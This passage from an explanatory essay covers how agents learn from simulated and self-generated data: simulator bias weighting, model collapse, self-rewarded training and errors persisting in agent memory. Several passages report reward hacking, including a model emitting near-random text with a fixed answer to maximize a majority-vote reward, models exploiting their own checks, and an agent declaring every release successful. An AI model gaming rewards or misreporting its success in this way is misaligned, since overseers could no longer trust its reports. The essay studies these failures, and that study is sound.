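(If the agent knew that the simulator was exactly 6 too high, it could subtract 6. The calculation with 37 is for an agent that knows roughly how large the bias is but not its direction.)

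In general, the simulator's weight should be

$$w=\frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_S^2+b^2},$$

where $\sigma_R^2$ and $\sigma_S^2$ are the variances of the real and simulated estimates and $b$ is the size of the bias. The next table keeps the simulator the same and changes how much real experience the agent has.

| Variance of the real estimate | Simulator's weight, ignoring bias | Simulator's weight, with a bias of 6 |
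|---|---|---|
| 100 (very few real episodes) | 99% | 73% |
| 4 | 80% | 10% |
| 0.4 (many real episodes) | 29% | 1% |

This explains some of the disagreement between supporters and critics of simulation. An agent with almost no real experience can reasonably rely heavily on a bad simulator, whereas an agent with plenty of real experience should almost ignore the same one. Running more simulated episodes doesn't change this, because it reduces $\sigma_S^2$ but not $b^2$.

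Using more simulators doesn't help much either if they share the same bias. The average of $m$ simulators with the same bias and otherwise independent errors has a mean squared error of $b^2+\sigma_S^2/m$. With ten simulators in the example, this error falls only from 37 to 36.1. But the apparent variance falls from 1 to 0.1, so an agent that weights by variance moves its estimate from 14.8 to 15.9, even further from the truth. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, although disagreement is a good warning of error. For example, ten language models trained on an outdated manual for the registry could agree perfectly and all be wrong.

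### Penalties for uncertainty

An agent that learns only from old records can't correct a simulator's mistakes by trying things out. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, deal with this by making the agent cautious. They train it in a simulator built from the records, but replace each reward with

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u(s,a)$ estimates how wrong the simulator might be about action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a familiar action has a simulated reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 0.5, and an untried one has a reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 3. With $\lambda=1$, the adjusted rewards are 7.5 and 7, so the agent prefers the familiar action. It would still take the untried one if the simulated reward were 11. A related method, MOReL, instead ends the simulated episode when the uncertainty passes a threshold. With MOPO's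 penalty, the agent can take a few risky steps and then return to familiar ground.

Yu and colleagues prove that the total penalized reward in the simulator never exceeds the policy's expected total in the real environment. But the proof requires $u$ to be at least as large as the simulator's true error everywhere, which nobody can check with old records alone. In practice, they estimate $u$ heuristically from the simulator's own predicted variance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes disagreement between several models as the typical measure for such methods, but disagreement doesn't reveal errors the models share.

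The guarantee also requires a very large penalty. Under the mildest of the paper's assumptions, $\lambda$ is $\gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, or 99 times the largest possible reward when $\gamma=0.99$, so an error estimate of 0.01 cancels almost all of the largest reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), which adapts MOPO for real robots, treats $\lambda$ as a setting to tune. A smaller penalty is more practical, but the proof does not cover it.

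### Where MBPO's advantage disappeared

MBPO's strong results came from a small set of tasks in OpenAI Gym. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) compared MBPO with SAC on six of those tasks and on 15 from the DeepMind Control Suite, which also contains simulated robots and uses the same physics engine. MBPO matched or beat SAC on the Gym tasks. On six of the DeepMind tasks, it never improved on a random policy, although SAC with the same settings did. The paper's conclusion describes MBPO as losing to SAC on all 15 DeepMind tasks, but its results section mentions some where MBPO learned as efficiently.

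Barkley and Fridovich-Keil simulated only one step at a time, so errors compounding over long branches can't explain the failures. Even over one step, the simulators were sometimes very inaccurate. On the DeepMind hopping tasks, the average error stayed above 100% of the size of the correct answer, which is worse than always predicting zero. On the Gym tasks, it settled well below 25%.

MBPO normally takes 95% of its training data from the simulator. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil varied this share on two of the tasks where MBPO had failed, and more simulated data led to lower rewards. On a task where a humanoid robot has to stand up, even a very small share of simulated data severely hurt performance.

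They then replaced the learned simulator with the physics engine, so that every simulated step was correct. The agent could now learn on tasks where it had failed completely, but on four of the six tasks in this test it still didn't consistently learn faster than SAC. Simulator error was therefore not the only problem. MBPO makes 20 updates for each real step, whereas SAC makes one, and too many updates can leave a neural network less able to learn. Periodically resetting the agent's networks helped MBPO on some tasks, but SAC with the same resets usually did better.

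Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's claim that the gap is fundamental now looks too strong. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), a follow-up, reports that two changes to MBPO let it outperform SAC on all but two of the DeepMind tasks tested. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also acknowledge that DreamerV3, another agent that practises in a world model, learns very efficiently on this benchmark. But the follow-up found the same failures in two methods designed to filter, penalize or reject uncertain simulated data, which is a reason not to rely on uncertainty estimates alone.

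Language-model agents have done better with simulated data so far. Li, Inan and colleagues found that, with training sets of equal size, simulated episodes were about as good as real ones on OfficeBench and on AgentBench, a collection of agent tasks, and better on $\tau^2$-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The half-and-half mixture in *From Word to World* also worked well. But neither group varied the share of simulated data step by step, as Barkley and Fridovich-Keil did, so these results don't show at what share simulated data would start to do harm.

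### Measuring the right weight

To choose a weight for a simulator's estimates, developers need to know its bias in the situations the agent now reaches. They can measure this with paired predictions:

1. Choose, say, 25 fresh tasks in the real environment.
2. Before each task, have the simulator predict the total reward that the agent's current policy will earn.
3. Run the same policy on the real task and subtract the real reward from the prediction.

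The average difference estimates the bias $b$. If the average is 6 and the 25 differences have a standard deviation of 5, the standard error is $5/\sqrt{25}=1$, so an average this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Developers can then put the estimate of $b$ into the formula for $w$. They should repeat the measurement after further training, because the agent may have learned to exploit a simulator error it rarely encountered before.

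They should also measure the error over several numbers of steps, since a simulator may be reliable for five steps but useless for fifty. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) recommends tracking a task-relevant measure as the simulated episode gets longer, and notes that researchers rarely evaluate MBPO's shortened branches this way. In their survey of agent environments, Li, Jin and colleagues also say the fidelity of generated environments is under-researched.

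The best share of simulated data in training may differ from the right weight for an estimate. Even a perfect simulator didn't reliably help MBPO, so a low measured error isn't enough to determine that share. A more direct test is to train several copies of the agent with, for example, 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% simulated data, give each the same number of real steps and updates, and compare them on fresh tasks in the real environment. The 0% copy is essential because it would have been the best one on the task with the standing humanoid robot.

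## What happens when a model is trained on its own output

Developers can measure a simulator's bias and correct for it while the simulator and the agent are separate. Once the agent's model trains on generated text, training encodes any errors in that text in its weights, and the model will repeat them in the next batch of training data it generates.

### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a series of language models, each on the output of the one before. They started with OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, and trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) in the articles, the model then predicted the next 64. The researchers trained the next model on these predictions, which formed a dataset of the same size as the original. They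 continued for nine generations.

The researchers tested every model on real Wikipedia text and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it has to choose between. The model trained on the real articles scored 34. When later rounds included no real articles, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When every round included a random 10% of the original articles, the models got only slightly worse, although they also made twice as many passes through their data. In one example without real articles, the ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits in different colours.

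Rare content disappeared first. If one release log in a thousand contains a certain error message, a batch of 1,000 generated logs has a 37% chance of not containing it, even if the model generates the message at the correct rate. If the message is missing, the next model has no examples of it and will probably never generate it. This is a particular problem for an agent, because rare failures are often what it most needs to learn about.

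Shumailov and colleagues probably sped up the loss by generating text with beam search, which looks for likely sequences instead of sampling at random. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that such methods produce too much common text even if the model has learned the true distribution exactly.

### Refitting a normal distribution

Random sampling alone also causes collapse, as a normal distribution shows. Draw $n$ samples from it, fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, draw $n$ samples from that one, and repeat. The estimated variance is

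$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2.$$

The variance estimate is too low on average because the samples lie closer to their own mean $\bar x$ than to the true one. With 10 samples per round, each round keeps 90% of the variance on average, so after 20 rounds the expected variance is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12% of the original. By then the mean has also drifted, typically by about 0.94 of the original standard deviation.

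Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes the bias in each variance estimate but doesn't prevent collapse. The average variance over many runs stays at 100% of its original value, but only because a few runs end with a very large variance. In a typical run, about 10% is left after 20 rounds. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance eventually goes to zero even with this correction.

Drawing more samples per round slows the process greatly. With 1,000 samples per round, 98% of the expected variance remains after 20 rounds. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that with $n$ samples per round, the standard deviation reaches zero after roughly $n$ rounds. It also finds that the time a model takes to forget a word is approximately proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text.

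### Keeping the real data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't usually throw away their old data. They trained small language models on simple children's stories. After each round, they either replaced the dataset with the model's output or added the output to the original stories and everything generated since. Replacing the data made the models worse with each round, but accumulating it kept the error the same or lowered it.

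Accumulation also gives each new model more data, so they ran a third version with equally large datasets that contained only the latest model's output. The models still got worse, though more slowly. The same three procedures give these results for the normal distribution:

| Data for the fit in round $i$ | Expected variance after 20 rounds | Eventual result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 samples from the last fit | 12% | Falls to zero |
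| $10i$ samples from the last fit | 69% | Falls to zero very slowly |
| The 10 real samples and 10 more from each fit since | 85% | Levels off at 84% |

With accumulation, round $i$ reduces the expected variance by a fraction of only $\frac{1}{10i^2}$, because the new samples are a shrinking part of the dataset. These losses add up to a finite total. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models. The test error grows linearly with the number of rounds if the data are replaced, grows logarithmically in the third version, and stays below a fixed limit if the data accumulate.

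This doesn't contradict Shumailov and colleagues, whose theorem and worst results assume that the real data are gone. Their models did much better when trained with 10% of the original articles. Accumulation limits the error but doesn't improve the model. In the example, the first fit to 10 real samples has 90% of the true variance on average, and no amount of generated data restores the missing 10%. Accumulation also worked less well for a model that generated faces, where the error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared.

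### How much real data is enough

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a statistical model to show that collapse is unavoidable when training on synthetic data alone, and estimates how much synthetic data can be mixed with real data before collapse occurs. Later work largely agrees on keeping the original data. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) cites several studies in which this kept the error bounded, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also lists adding new real data in each round as a remedy.

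Researchers have not agreed on a safe percentage of synthetic data for training. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that even a small share can be harmful, while *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) notes the argument, made in later analyses, that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions.

The effect of mixing in real data depends on the total amount of data as well as the share that is real, so no single percentage fits every case. Suppose a normal distribution is refitted each round to one fresh real sample and nine samples from the previous fit. Its expected variance settles at 64% of the original instead of falling to zero. With 10 real samples and 90 generated ones, it settles at 95%, although the real share is still 10%.

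*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* also reduces the damage by selecting which samples to train on. Selecting samples with a reliable check can do more, because the check can add information that the model lacks.

### Filtering by known answers

STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, is an early method of this kind from 2022. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, it has a language model write out its reasoning on a set of problems and uses the results to train the model. The developers already know the answers, so the procedure is simple:

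1. The model writes a chain of reasoning and an answer for each problem.
2. The system keeps the chains that end in the correct answer.
3. If the model fails, the system gives it the answer and asks for reasoning that leads there.
4. The model trains on the chains the system kept, and the process starts again.

Checking against known answers keeps wrong final answers out of the training data, but not bad reasoning. Two mistakes can cancel out, and a model that is given the answer can write a plausible argument for it without being able to find the answer on its own. An agent's store of successful episodes has the same weakness, because some successes contain bad decisions. STaR also needs a known answer for every problem, so researchers looked for rewards that don't need one.

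### Rewarding the most common answer

The simplest such reward uses a majority vote. The model answers the same question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one, $\hat a$, earns a reward:

$$r(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer in } y \text{ is } \hat a,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. The majority vote of 15 attempts is right about 79% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 21% of the time. All the votes come from the same model, so adding more makes the result more predictable but not necessarily more accurate.

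*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward eventually pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right. If a wrong answer wins the vote, training makes it more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. The reward rises as the error is reinforced in the weights, which looks like progress.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested the reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. In each training step, the model answered each of 16 problems 32 times. The researchers trained it separately on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems outside those sets.

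The model's accuracy peaked at about double its level before training. On two of the training sets, it roughly matched a model trained with the correct answers. On the third, DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, it reached 75% of that model's final performance after 400 to 600 steps. Then its accuracy collapsed while its reward jumped. It was now producing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earns the full majority-vote reward because all 32 attempts agree.

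Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

- They kept 1% of DAPO, with correct answers, to test the model during training. This was enough to show when to stop.
- They took the majority votes from the original model and never updated them. Training was more stable and the results were about as good.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems, which they could identify by how strongly the model's answers agreed. The model kept improving through three passes.

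### Later tests of self-rewarded training

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compared majority voting with four rewards based on the model's confidence. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five. Even with the most stable settings in the study, the model collapsed after about 1,000 training steps. Rewarding answers for high total probability made them very short, and rewarding low uncertainty per token made them repetitive.

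They also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time. The model's answer changed between right and wrong on only three of them. On the other 22, training just made the model's most likely answer even more likely.

Different models fail at different times. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a model specialized in mathematics stayed stable under majority voting, and only on mathematics. The damage can also be narrower than the scores suggest. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that a collapse under majority voting hardly affected the model's performance on programming and general knowledge, probably because the model had mainly learned to end otherwise orderly reasoning with a fixed wrong answer.

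He and colleagues found that training on 128 problems or fewer was stable for 600 steps, but training on 512 or more always led to collapse. When they trained a model on 32 problems where its majority answer was almost always wrong, it still got better at other problems.

Two preprints from October 2026 help to explain this. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that a model learns from many problems in each update. Wrong votes on unrelated problems push the weights in unrelated directions, so their effects mostly cancel out, while correct votes push in a shared direction and add up.

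The researchers tested this by comparing the update from a faulty reward with the update from correct answers. A cosine of 1 means that the two updates point the same way in expectation, and 0 means they are unrelated. When the researchers reversed 20% of the correct rewards at random, the estimated cosine was still about 1. When they chose the same share by response length, it fell to 0.29, and when they reversed 31% this way, it was negative. So errors that follow a common pattern are much more dangerous than the same number of unrelated errors. The majority vote's errors behaved like the random ones.

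But the errors didn't cancel completely. Twenty steps of training with majority-vote rewards raised the accuracy of the model's majority answers on a mathematics benchmark from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with correct answers raised it to 84.5%. Wilson and colleagues also found that errors accumulated slightly faster over successive steps than unrelated errors would.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains how a small shared error could take over. Suppose a model trains on $N$ problems, and one parameter makes a particular answer more likely on all of them. Learning specific to each problem gets only $1/N$ of the training signal, whereas the shared parameter receives the signal from every problem. With more problems, the model takes longer to settle on separate answers, and the shared bias has more time to grow. In Ding's simplified model, collapse begins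 at about

$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\ln\left[F^*/F(a)\right]}$$

problems. Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial shared bias and $\lambda$ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each answer. $F(a)$ is the strength of the push towards the model's preferred answer at its initial confidence $a$, and $F^*$ is the greatest strength that push can have.

For example, if the model gives its preferred answer 62% of the time and votes with three samples, the threshold is about 900 problems when $\delta=0.01$ and $\lambda=0.1$. Doubling $\lambda$ lowers the threshold to about 220. If the model starts out confident enough, the shared bias shrinks instead, and there is no collapse.

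Ding also trained a small neural network in this way. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. The theory predicted individual runs less accurately and underestimated how often they collapsed.

The two preprints are compatible. Wilson and colleagues studied short runs in which the errors still mostly cancelled, and Ding explains how the remaining errors can grow. But they leave a disagreement about Shafayat and colleagues' second remedy. In Wilson and colleagues' tests, votes from the original model were nearly as accurate as votes from the current model but provided much less of the useful update. Fixed votes may therefore make training more stable but learning slower.

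### The generation-verification gap

A model can learn from its own judgements only if they favour its better answers. Researchers call the difference this makes the generation-verification gap, and *Mind the Gap* (2024) measures it for many language models. For a model that accepts or rejects its own answers, the gap is

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{accepted})-P(\text{correct}).$$

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, and it accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. About 82% of the accepted answers are correct, a gap of 22 points over the original 60%. If it instead accepts 60% of the correct answers and 90% of the wrong ones, only half of the accepted answers are correct. The gap is −10 points, and training on those answers would probably make the model worse.

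Larger models don't always have larger gaps. On school mathematics problems, *Mind the Gap* reports a relative gap of 9.1% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-1.5, −5.6% for the 14-billion version and 6.1% for the 72-billion version, when each combined three ways of checking. For the 14-billion version, the gap was positive when the model reasoned before judging but negative when it used a multiple-choice check.

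The accuracy gap between a majority vote and a single attempt can also disappear during training. Once all of a model's attempts at a problem agree, the vote is only as accurate as a single attempt, so the model can't learn anything more from it.

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. He and colleagues trained models on a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and had each model check its own solutions. Around step 200, the checks became less accurate as the model began to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered, and the model's true score kept rising. Training on these checks worked much better than rewarding confidence. The advantage came from the task, because checking a solution only requires doing the arithmetic.

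### Agents whose environment answers back

He et al. expect rewards from compilers, proof checkers and scientific simulators to hold up better than those from a model's own judgement. A compiler doesn't become less reliable when the model that writes the code changes. Absolute Zero's code executor is one such check.

An agent that acts in a real environment also keeps receiving observations that its own model didn't generate, such as the registry's error messages in the invented software release. This is close to adding fresh real samples in each round, so the agent's predictions about the registry are less likely to become inaccurate.

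That protection depends on which parts of an episode are real. A simulated registry doesn't provide it. Even with a real registry, an agent that judges its own success can learn to declare every release successful. Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that this would be especially harmful if the agent misjudged every task in the same way.

The evidence for agents is indirect, because the experiments on self-rewarded training mostly used mathematics problems and models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. A model answering a mathematics problem gets no feedback from an environment while it works. An agent on a long task has more chances to notice a mistake, but it can also make mistakes at more steps.

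Even a perfect verifier doesn't preserve variety. Suppose the release agent has two reliable ways to publish a package and uses one 10% of the time. If it trains only on its latest 10 successful releases, there is a 35% chance that none used the rarer method, and the agent may stop using it. It would then be unprepared if the registry dropped support for the common method. Keeping older successful releases in the training data makes this less likely, just as keeping the 10 real samples preserved most of the variance.

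## How wrong lessons persist in an agent's written memory

An agent can learn to repeat its own mistakes even if nobody trains its model, because the lessons in its written memory affect what it does, and new lessons come from the records of what it did.

In the invented software release, the rule about rerunning failed tests could grow stronger in this way. After following it for a while, the agent reviews its logs, finds several releases that went out after a rerun, and writes a new rule: "the date test is unreliable, so ignore its first failure". The agent executed all of these releases, so it can learn a false lesson even from executed experience.

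### Agents copy what they retrieve

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied a simple written memory that stores past tasks with the agent's output on each. For a new task, the system retrieves the most similar past tasks and puts them in the prompt as examples. The researchers tested three agents based on GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes and runs code to answer questions about hospital records, AgentDriver predicts a short path for a car, and the CIC-IoT Agent identifies network attacks from traffic data. Only EHRAgent takes actions, because the other two work from recorded data.

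When a retrieved task closely resembled the new one, the agent's output usually resembled the old output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following, and they also found it with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Their main charts plot running averages, which can rise together just because the memory is growing, so the charts may make the connection look stronger than it is. Experiments that change what the memory contains are better evidence.

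The researchers compared four rules for what to store. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent solved.

| What the agent stores | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 100 to 180 initial records | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every episode | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Episodes that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Episodes that agree with the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

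Storing every episode gave worse results than storing none, although the difference was negligible for the CIC-IoT Agent. Checking episodes against the known answer worked best for all three agents. Having a language model approve them was less reliable, and AgentDriver did worse with this method than if it had stored nothing new.

To find out how much harm the errors did, Xiong and colleagues repeated the AgentDriver experiment with the same retrieved records, but replaced the agent's predicted path in each record with the correct one. AgentDriver immediately did better. When it stored every episode, or only those that a language model approved, the gap between the two runs widened over the 2,000 test cases. Bad paths in memory had led to more bad paths, which were then stored too. The researchers call this error propagation.

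With the strict check, the gap narrowed instead. By the end, AgentDriver did slightly better with its own stored paths than with the correct ones.

The number of records also mattered little, since a corrected memory of every episode worked about as well as a corrected memory of only the approved episodes, which was roughly half the size. In another test, the researchers added random noise to the initial paths and let the agent store nothing new. Its performance still dropped within 500 cases.

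### Deleting records that lead to failures

An agent can also store a record provisionally and delete it if it turns out to be harmful. Xiong and colleagues tried a rule that deletes a record once the agent has retrieved it about five times and the average result on those tasks is poor. This is close to the score that Sarukkai and colleagues used to choose between successful episodes. The effect depended on who judged the results:

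| Agent | Known answers as judge: before and after deletion | Language model as judge: before and after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | 38.9 → 42.7 | 31.4 → 32.0 |
| AgentDriver | 50.9 → 51.8 | 37.0 → 34.0 |
| CIC-IoT Agent | 63.3 → 67.7 | 60.7 → 53.1 |

An unreliable judge does damage twice here, because it lets bad records in and later removes good ones.

With the strict judge, many of the deleted records described tasks similar to the new ones, but the agent's new output didn't resemble the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay. It is less obvious than an error in the record, and such a record takes up space in the prompt without giving the agent much guidance.

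A second rule deletes records that the agent has rarely or never retrieved in the last 200 or 300 tasks. With the strict judge, this removed 60% to 83% of the records and changed the success rates by no more than 1.5 points. Using both rules, EHRAgent solved 42.9% of its tasks with 248 records, up from 38.9% with 1,012 records and no deletion.

### Errors that return in new lessons

The agents in these experiments reused whole episodes. An agent that writes general rules has a further problem, because deleting a false rule doesn't delete the episodes in which the agent followed it. If someone removes the rule about rerunning failed tests, the logs still contain apparently successful reruns, and the agent may derive the same rule from them again.

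Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, a preprint, call this error reproduction, to distinguish it from the direct reuse of a faulty record or rule. They write the sequence as

$$s_{\text{old}}\longrightarrow e\longrightarrow H\longrightarrow s_{\text{new}},$$

where $s_{\text{old}}$ is the stored rule, $e$ is an episode in which the agent had read it, $H$ is the set of records the agent later reviews, and $s_{\text{new}}$ is the rule it writes from them.

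Their proposed remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps the episodes and throws away the lessons. For each task, the system does the following:

1. It looks up as many as ten similar past tasks in a log of how the agent used its records each time and whether it succeeded.
2. It chooses between four ways of using the records now. The agent can read them as they are, or a language model can extract useful actions from successes, write a plan based on successes, or write warnings based on failures.
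3. The agent attempts the task with the records or the new guidance in its prompt.
4. The system stores the episode and its outcome, and discards the guidance.

After an initial trial period, the system usually picks the method $\mu$ with the highest score

$$U(\mu)=\hat r(\mu)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_\mu}}.$$

Here $\hat r(\mu)$ is the method's average reward on the similar tasks, with more weight on the closest and most recent ones. The reward for a success is 1, minus 0.05 if a language model had to write guidance. $N$ is the number of similar tasks found, $n_\mu$ is how many of them used this method, and $c$ is 0.5. With ten similar tasks, a method used twice gets a bonus of 0.54 and one used five times gets 0.34. The bonus gives another chance to a method that has failed once or twice. The system also picks a method at random 10% of the time.

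Wang and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld with three open models. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, and the table shows the percentage of separate test tasks it solved afterwards. The agent without memory is ReAct, a standard design in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting.

| Model and benchmark | No memory | Stored episodes | Stored lessons | Both | Anti-Persistence |
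|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
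| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
| Average | 40.6 | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 59.9 |

Anti-Persistence has the highest average, and stored episodes mostly worked better than stored lessons. But the paper's title is too strong, because an agent with stored lessons beat the agent without memory in all nine settings. Anti-Persistence also made slightly fewer language-model calls than the other memory designs, about 9.3 per task compared with 9.5 for stored episodes.

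Some of its lead may come from choosing how to use the records for each task. To isolate the effect of keeping lessons, Wang and colleagues ran a version that stored its guidance for later tasks. This version did worse in all four settings. Qwen3-Coder-Next lost 3.3 points on ALFWorld and 6.7 on WebShop, and Llama-4-Scout lost 12.3 on WebShop. On ALFWorld, Llama-4-Scout fell from 54.7% to 26.7%, slightly below its score with no memory at all.

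These results support discarding lessons after use, at least with these models, but they don't show that error reproduction caused the losses. To investigate this, Wang and colleagues traced which old lessons the agent had read before the episodes that produced each new one. They flagged a lesson as bad if the success rate was at least 5 points lower on tasks where the agent retrieved it. In most of the six settings, new lessons were more likely to be bad if they descended from a bad one, by up to 55 points.

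This is only a correlation. An agent may retrieve certain lessons mainly on hard tasks, which would make both the old lessons and the ones derived from them look bad. The paper doesn't give the number of lessons in each group. Error reproduction is plausible, but to test it, researchers would have to plant a false lesson, delete it and count how often it returns.

Wang and colleagues did plant false rules in another test, but only to measure their immediate effect. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 23% of 30 AppWorld tasks without any written skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones. With incorrect skills, the model solved only about one task fewer than with none, so the harm in this test came mainly from lacking correct skills.

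Discarding every lesson also has a drawback, because the agent has to work out reliable knowledge again each time. Keeping only good lessons would be better if the agent could identify them. When GPT-5.5 filtered the stored lessons on WebShop, the agent's success rate rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the researchers permanently added the selected lessons to Anti-Persistence, its success rate fell from 56% to 44%.

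### Lessons written after bad luck

Even a correct outcome can lead to a bad lesson if it was due to chance. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, separated chance from skill by scripting both the agent's decision and its outcome. The preprint uses 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records, each with two tools that differ only in reliability. A log of several hundred runs shows that one tool works 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. The experiment had three steps:

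1. A script produced the record of a previous run. The agent in it had chosen either the better or the worse tool, and the script assigned a success or a temporary failure.
2. A language model wrote a lesson from that record. It followed the instructions of ReasoningBank, which differ for successes and failures.
3. A fresh session of the same model received the full log, the result of the previous run and one note. It then named the tool it would use first in the next run.

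The note was either the lesson or an irrelevant fact. The log and the previous result already contained all the evidence behind the lesson, so the lesson should have made no difference. The table shows how often the 11 models chose the worse tool, on average.

| Previous run | With the lesson | With an irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Better tool failed by chance | 11.6% | 0.4% |
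| Worse tool succeeded by chance | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.1% |

To measure the effect of a chance failure on the lesson, Nakayashiki compared the two outcomes with each kind of note:

$$(11.6-0.1)-(0.4-0.1)=11.2\text{ points}.$$

The same calculation for a lucky success of the worse tool gives only 0.2 points. Lessons written after bad luck therefore changed later decisions, while those written after good luck hardly did. Good luck may have had so little effect because the models could see from the log that the tool was worse. A lucky success could more easily mislead an agent without such a log.

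Some of the 11.2 points may reflect reasonable caution, since a recent failure can mean that a tool is currently broken. In half of the tasks, the log included a note that failures were independent, so a recent failure was no reason for caution. The effect was 4.2 points in those tasks and 18.1 points in the rest.

The models behind this average also differed widely. When the better tool failed by chance, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never switched to the worse one, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39.1% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote in one lesson that "One failure is expected variance". The published examples of harmful lessons contained advice to switch tools after an error during a run, but the model that read them applied this advice to its first choice in the next run.

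Better instructions reduced the problem. ReasoningBank's instruction for failures is to explain why the run failed and how to prevent the failure, which presumes that the agent did something wrong. When Nakayashiki added a request to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, the share of worse choices after a chance failure fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. A single instruction for both outcomes, with an option to say that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%. But neither revision helped every model, and Nakayashiki didn't test whether these instructions make an agent ignore failures that do signal a change.

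The models read one lesson once and never ran a tool, so the study doesn't measure how long a wrong lesson lasts. Such a lesson could last a long time in a real agent, because an agent that stops using the better tool gets no further evidence about it.

### A claim that survived contrary observations

Wrong claims can also persist within a single episode. Some agents keep a short summary of their progress and rewrite it after every action, using the previous summary and the latest observation. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong et al., 2026) examines one such episode from ScienceWorld. The agent wrote in its summary that it was in the bathroom with a metal pot containing an unknown substance. It was actually in the kitchen and the pot was empty, as the game reported.

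The next summary corrected the location but kept the false claim about the pot. That claim survived several more rewrites, even though the game kept reporting that the pot was empty. It then became vague and finally disappeared without the agent correcting it. The location also became wrong again in a later summary.

Choi and colleagues chose this episode after the fact, and the agent used a small 3-billion-parameter model, so the example can't be used to estimate how often this happens. It does show that a claim repeated in ten successive summaries shouldn't count as ten pieces of evidence, since each summary may have copied the last, and that an agent can receive the right observation and fail to use it. The Pokémon agent's misplaced building was a similar error, and a separate review of the original log corrected it.

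### Which errors further execution reveals

Wrong lessons have several causes, and an agent can discover some much more easily than others by continuing to work. The examples in the table come from the invented release.
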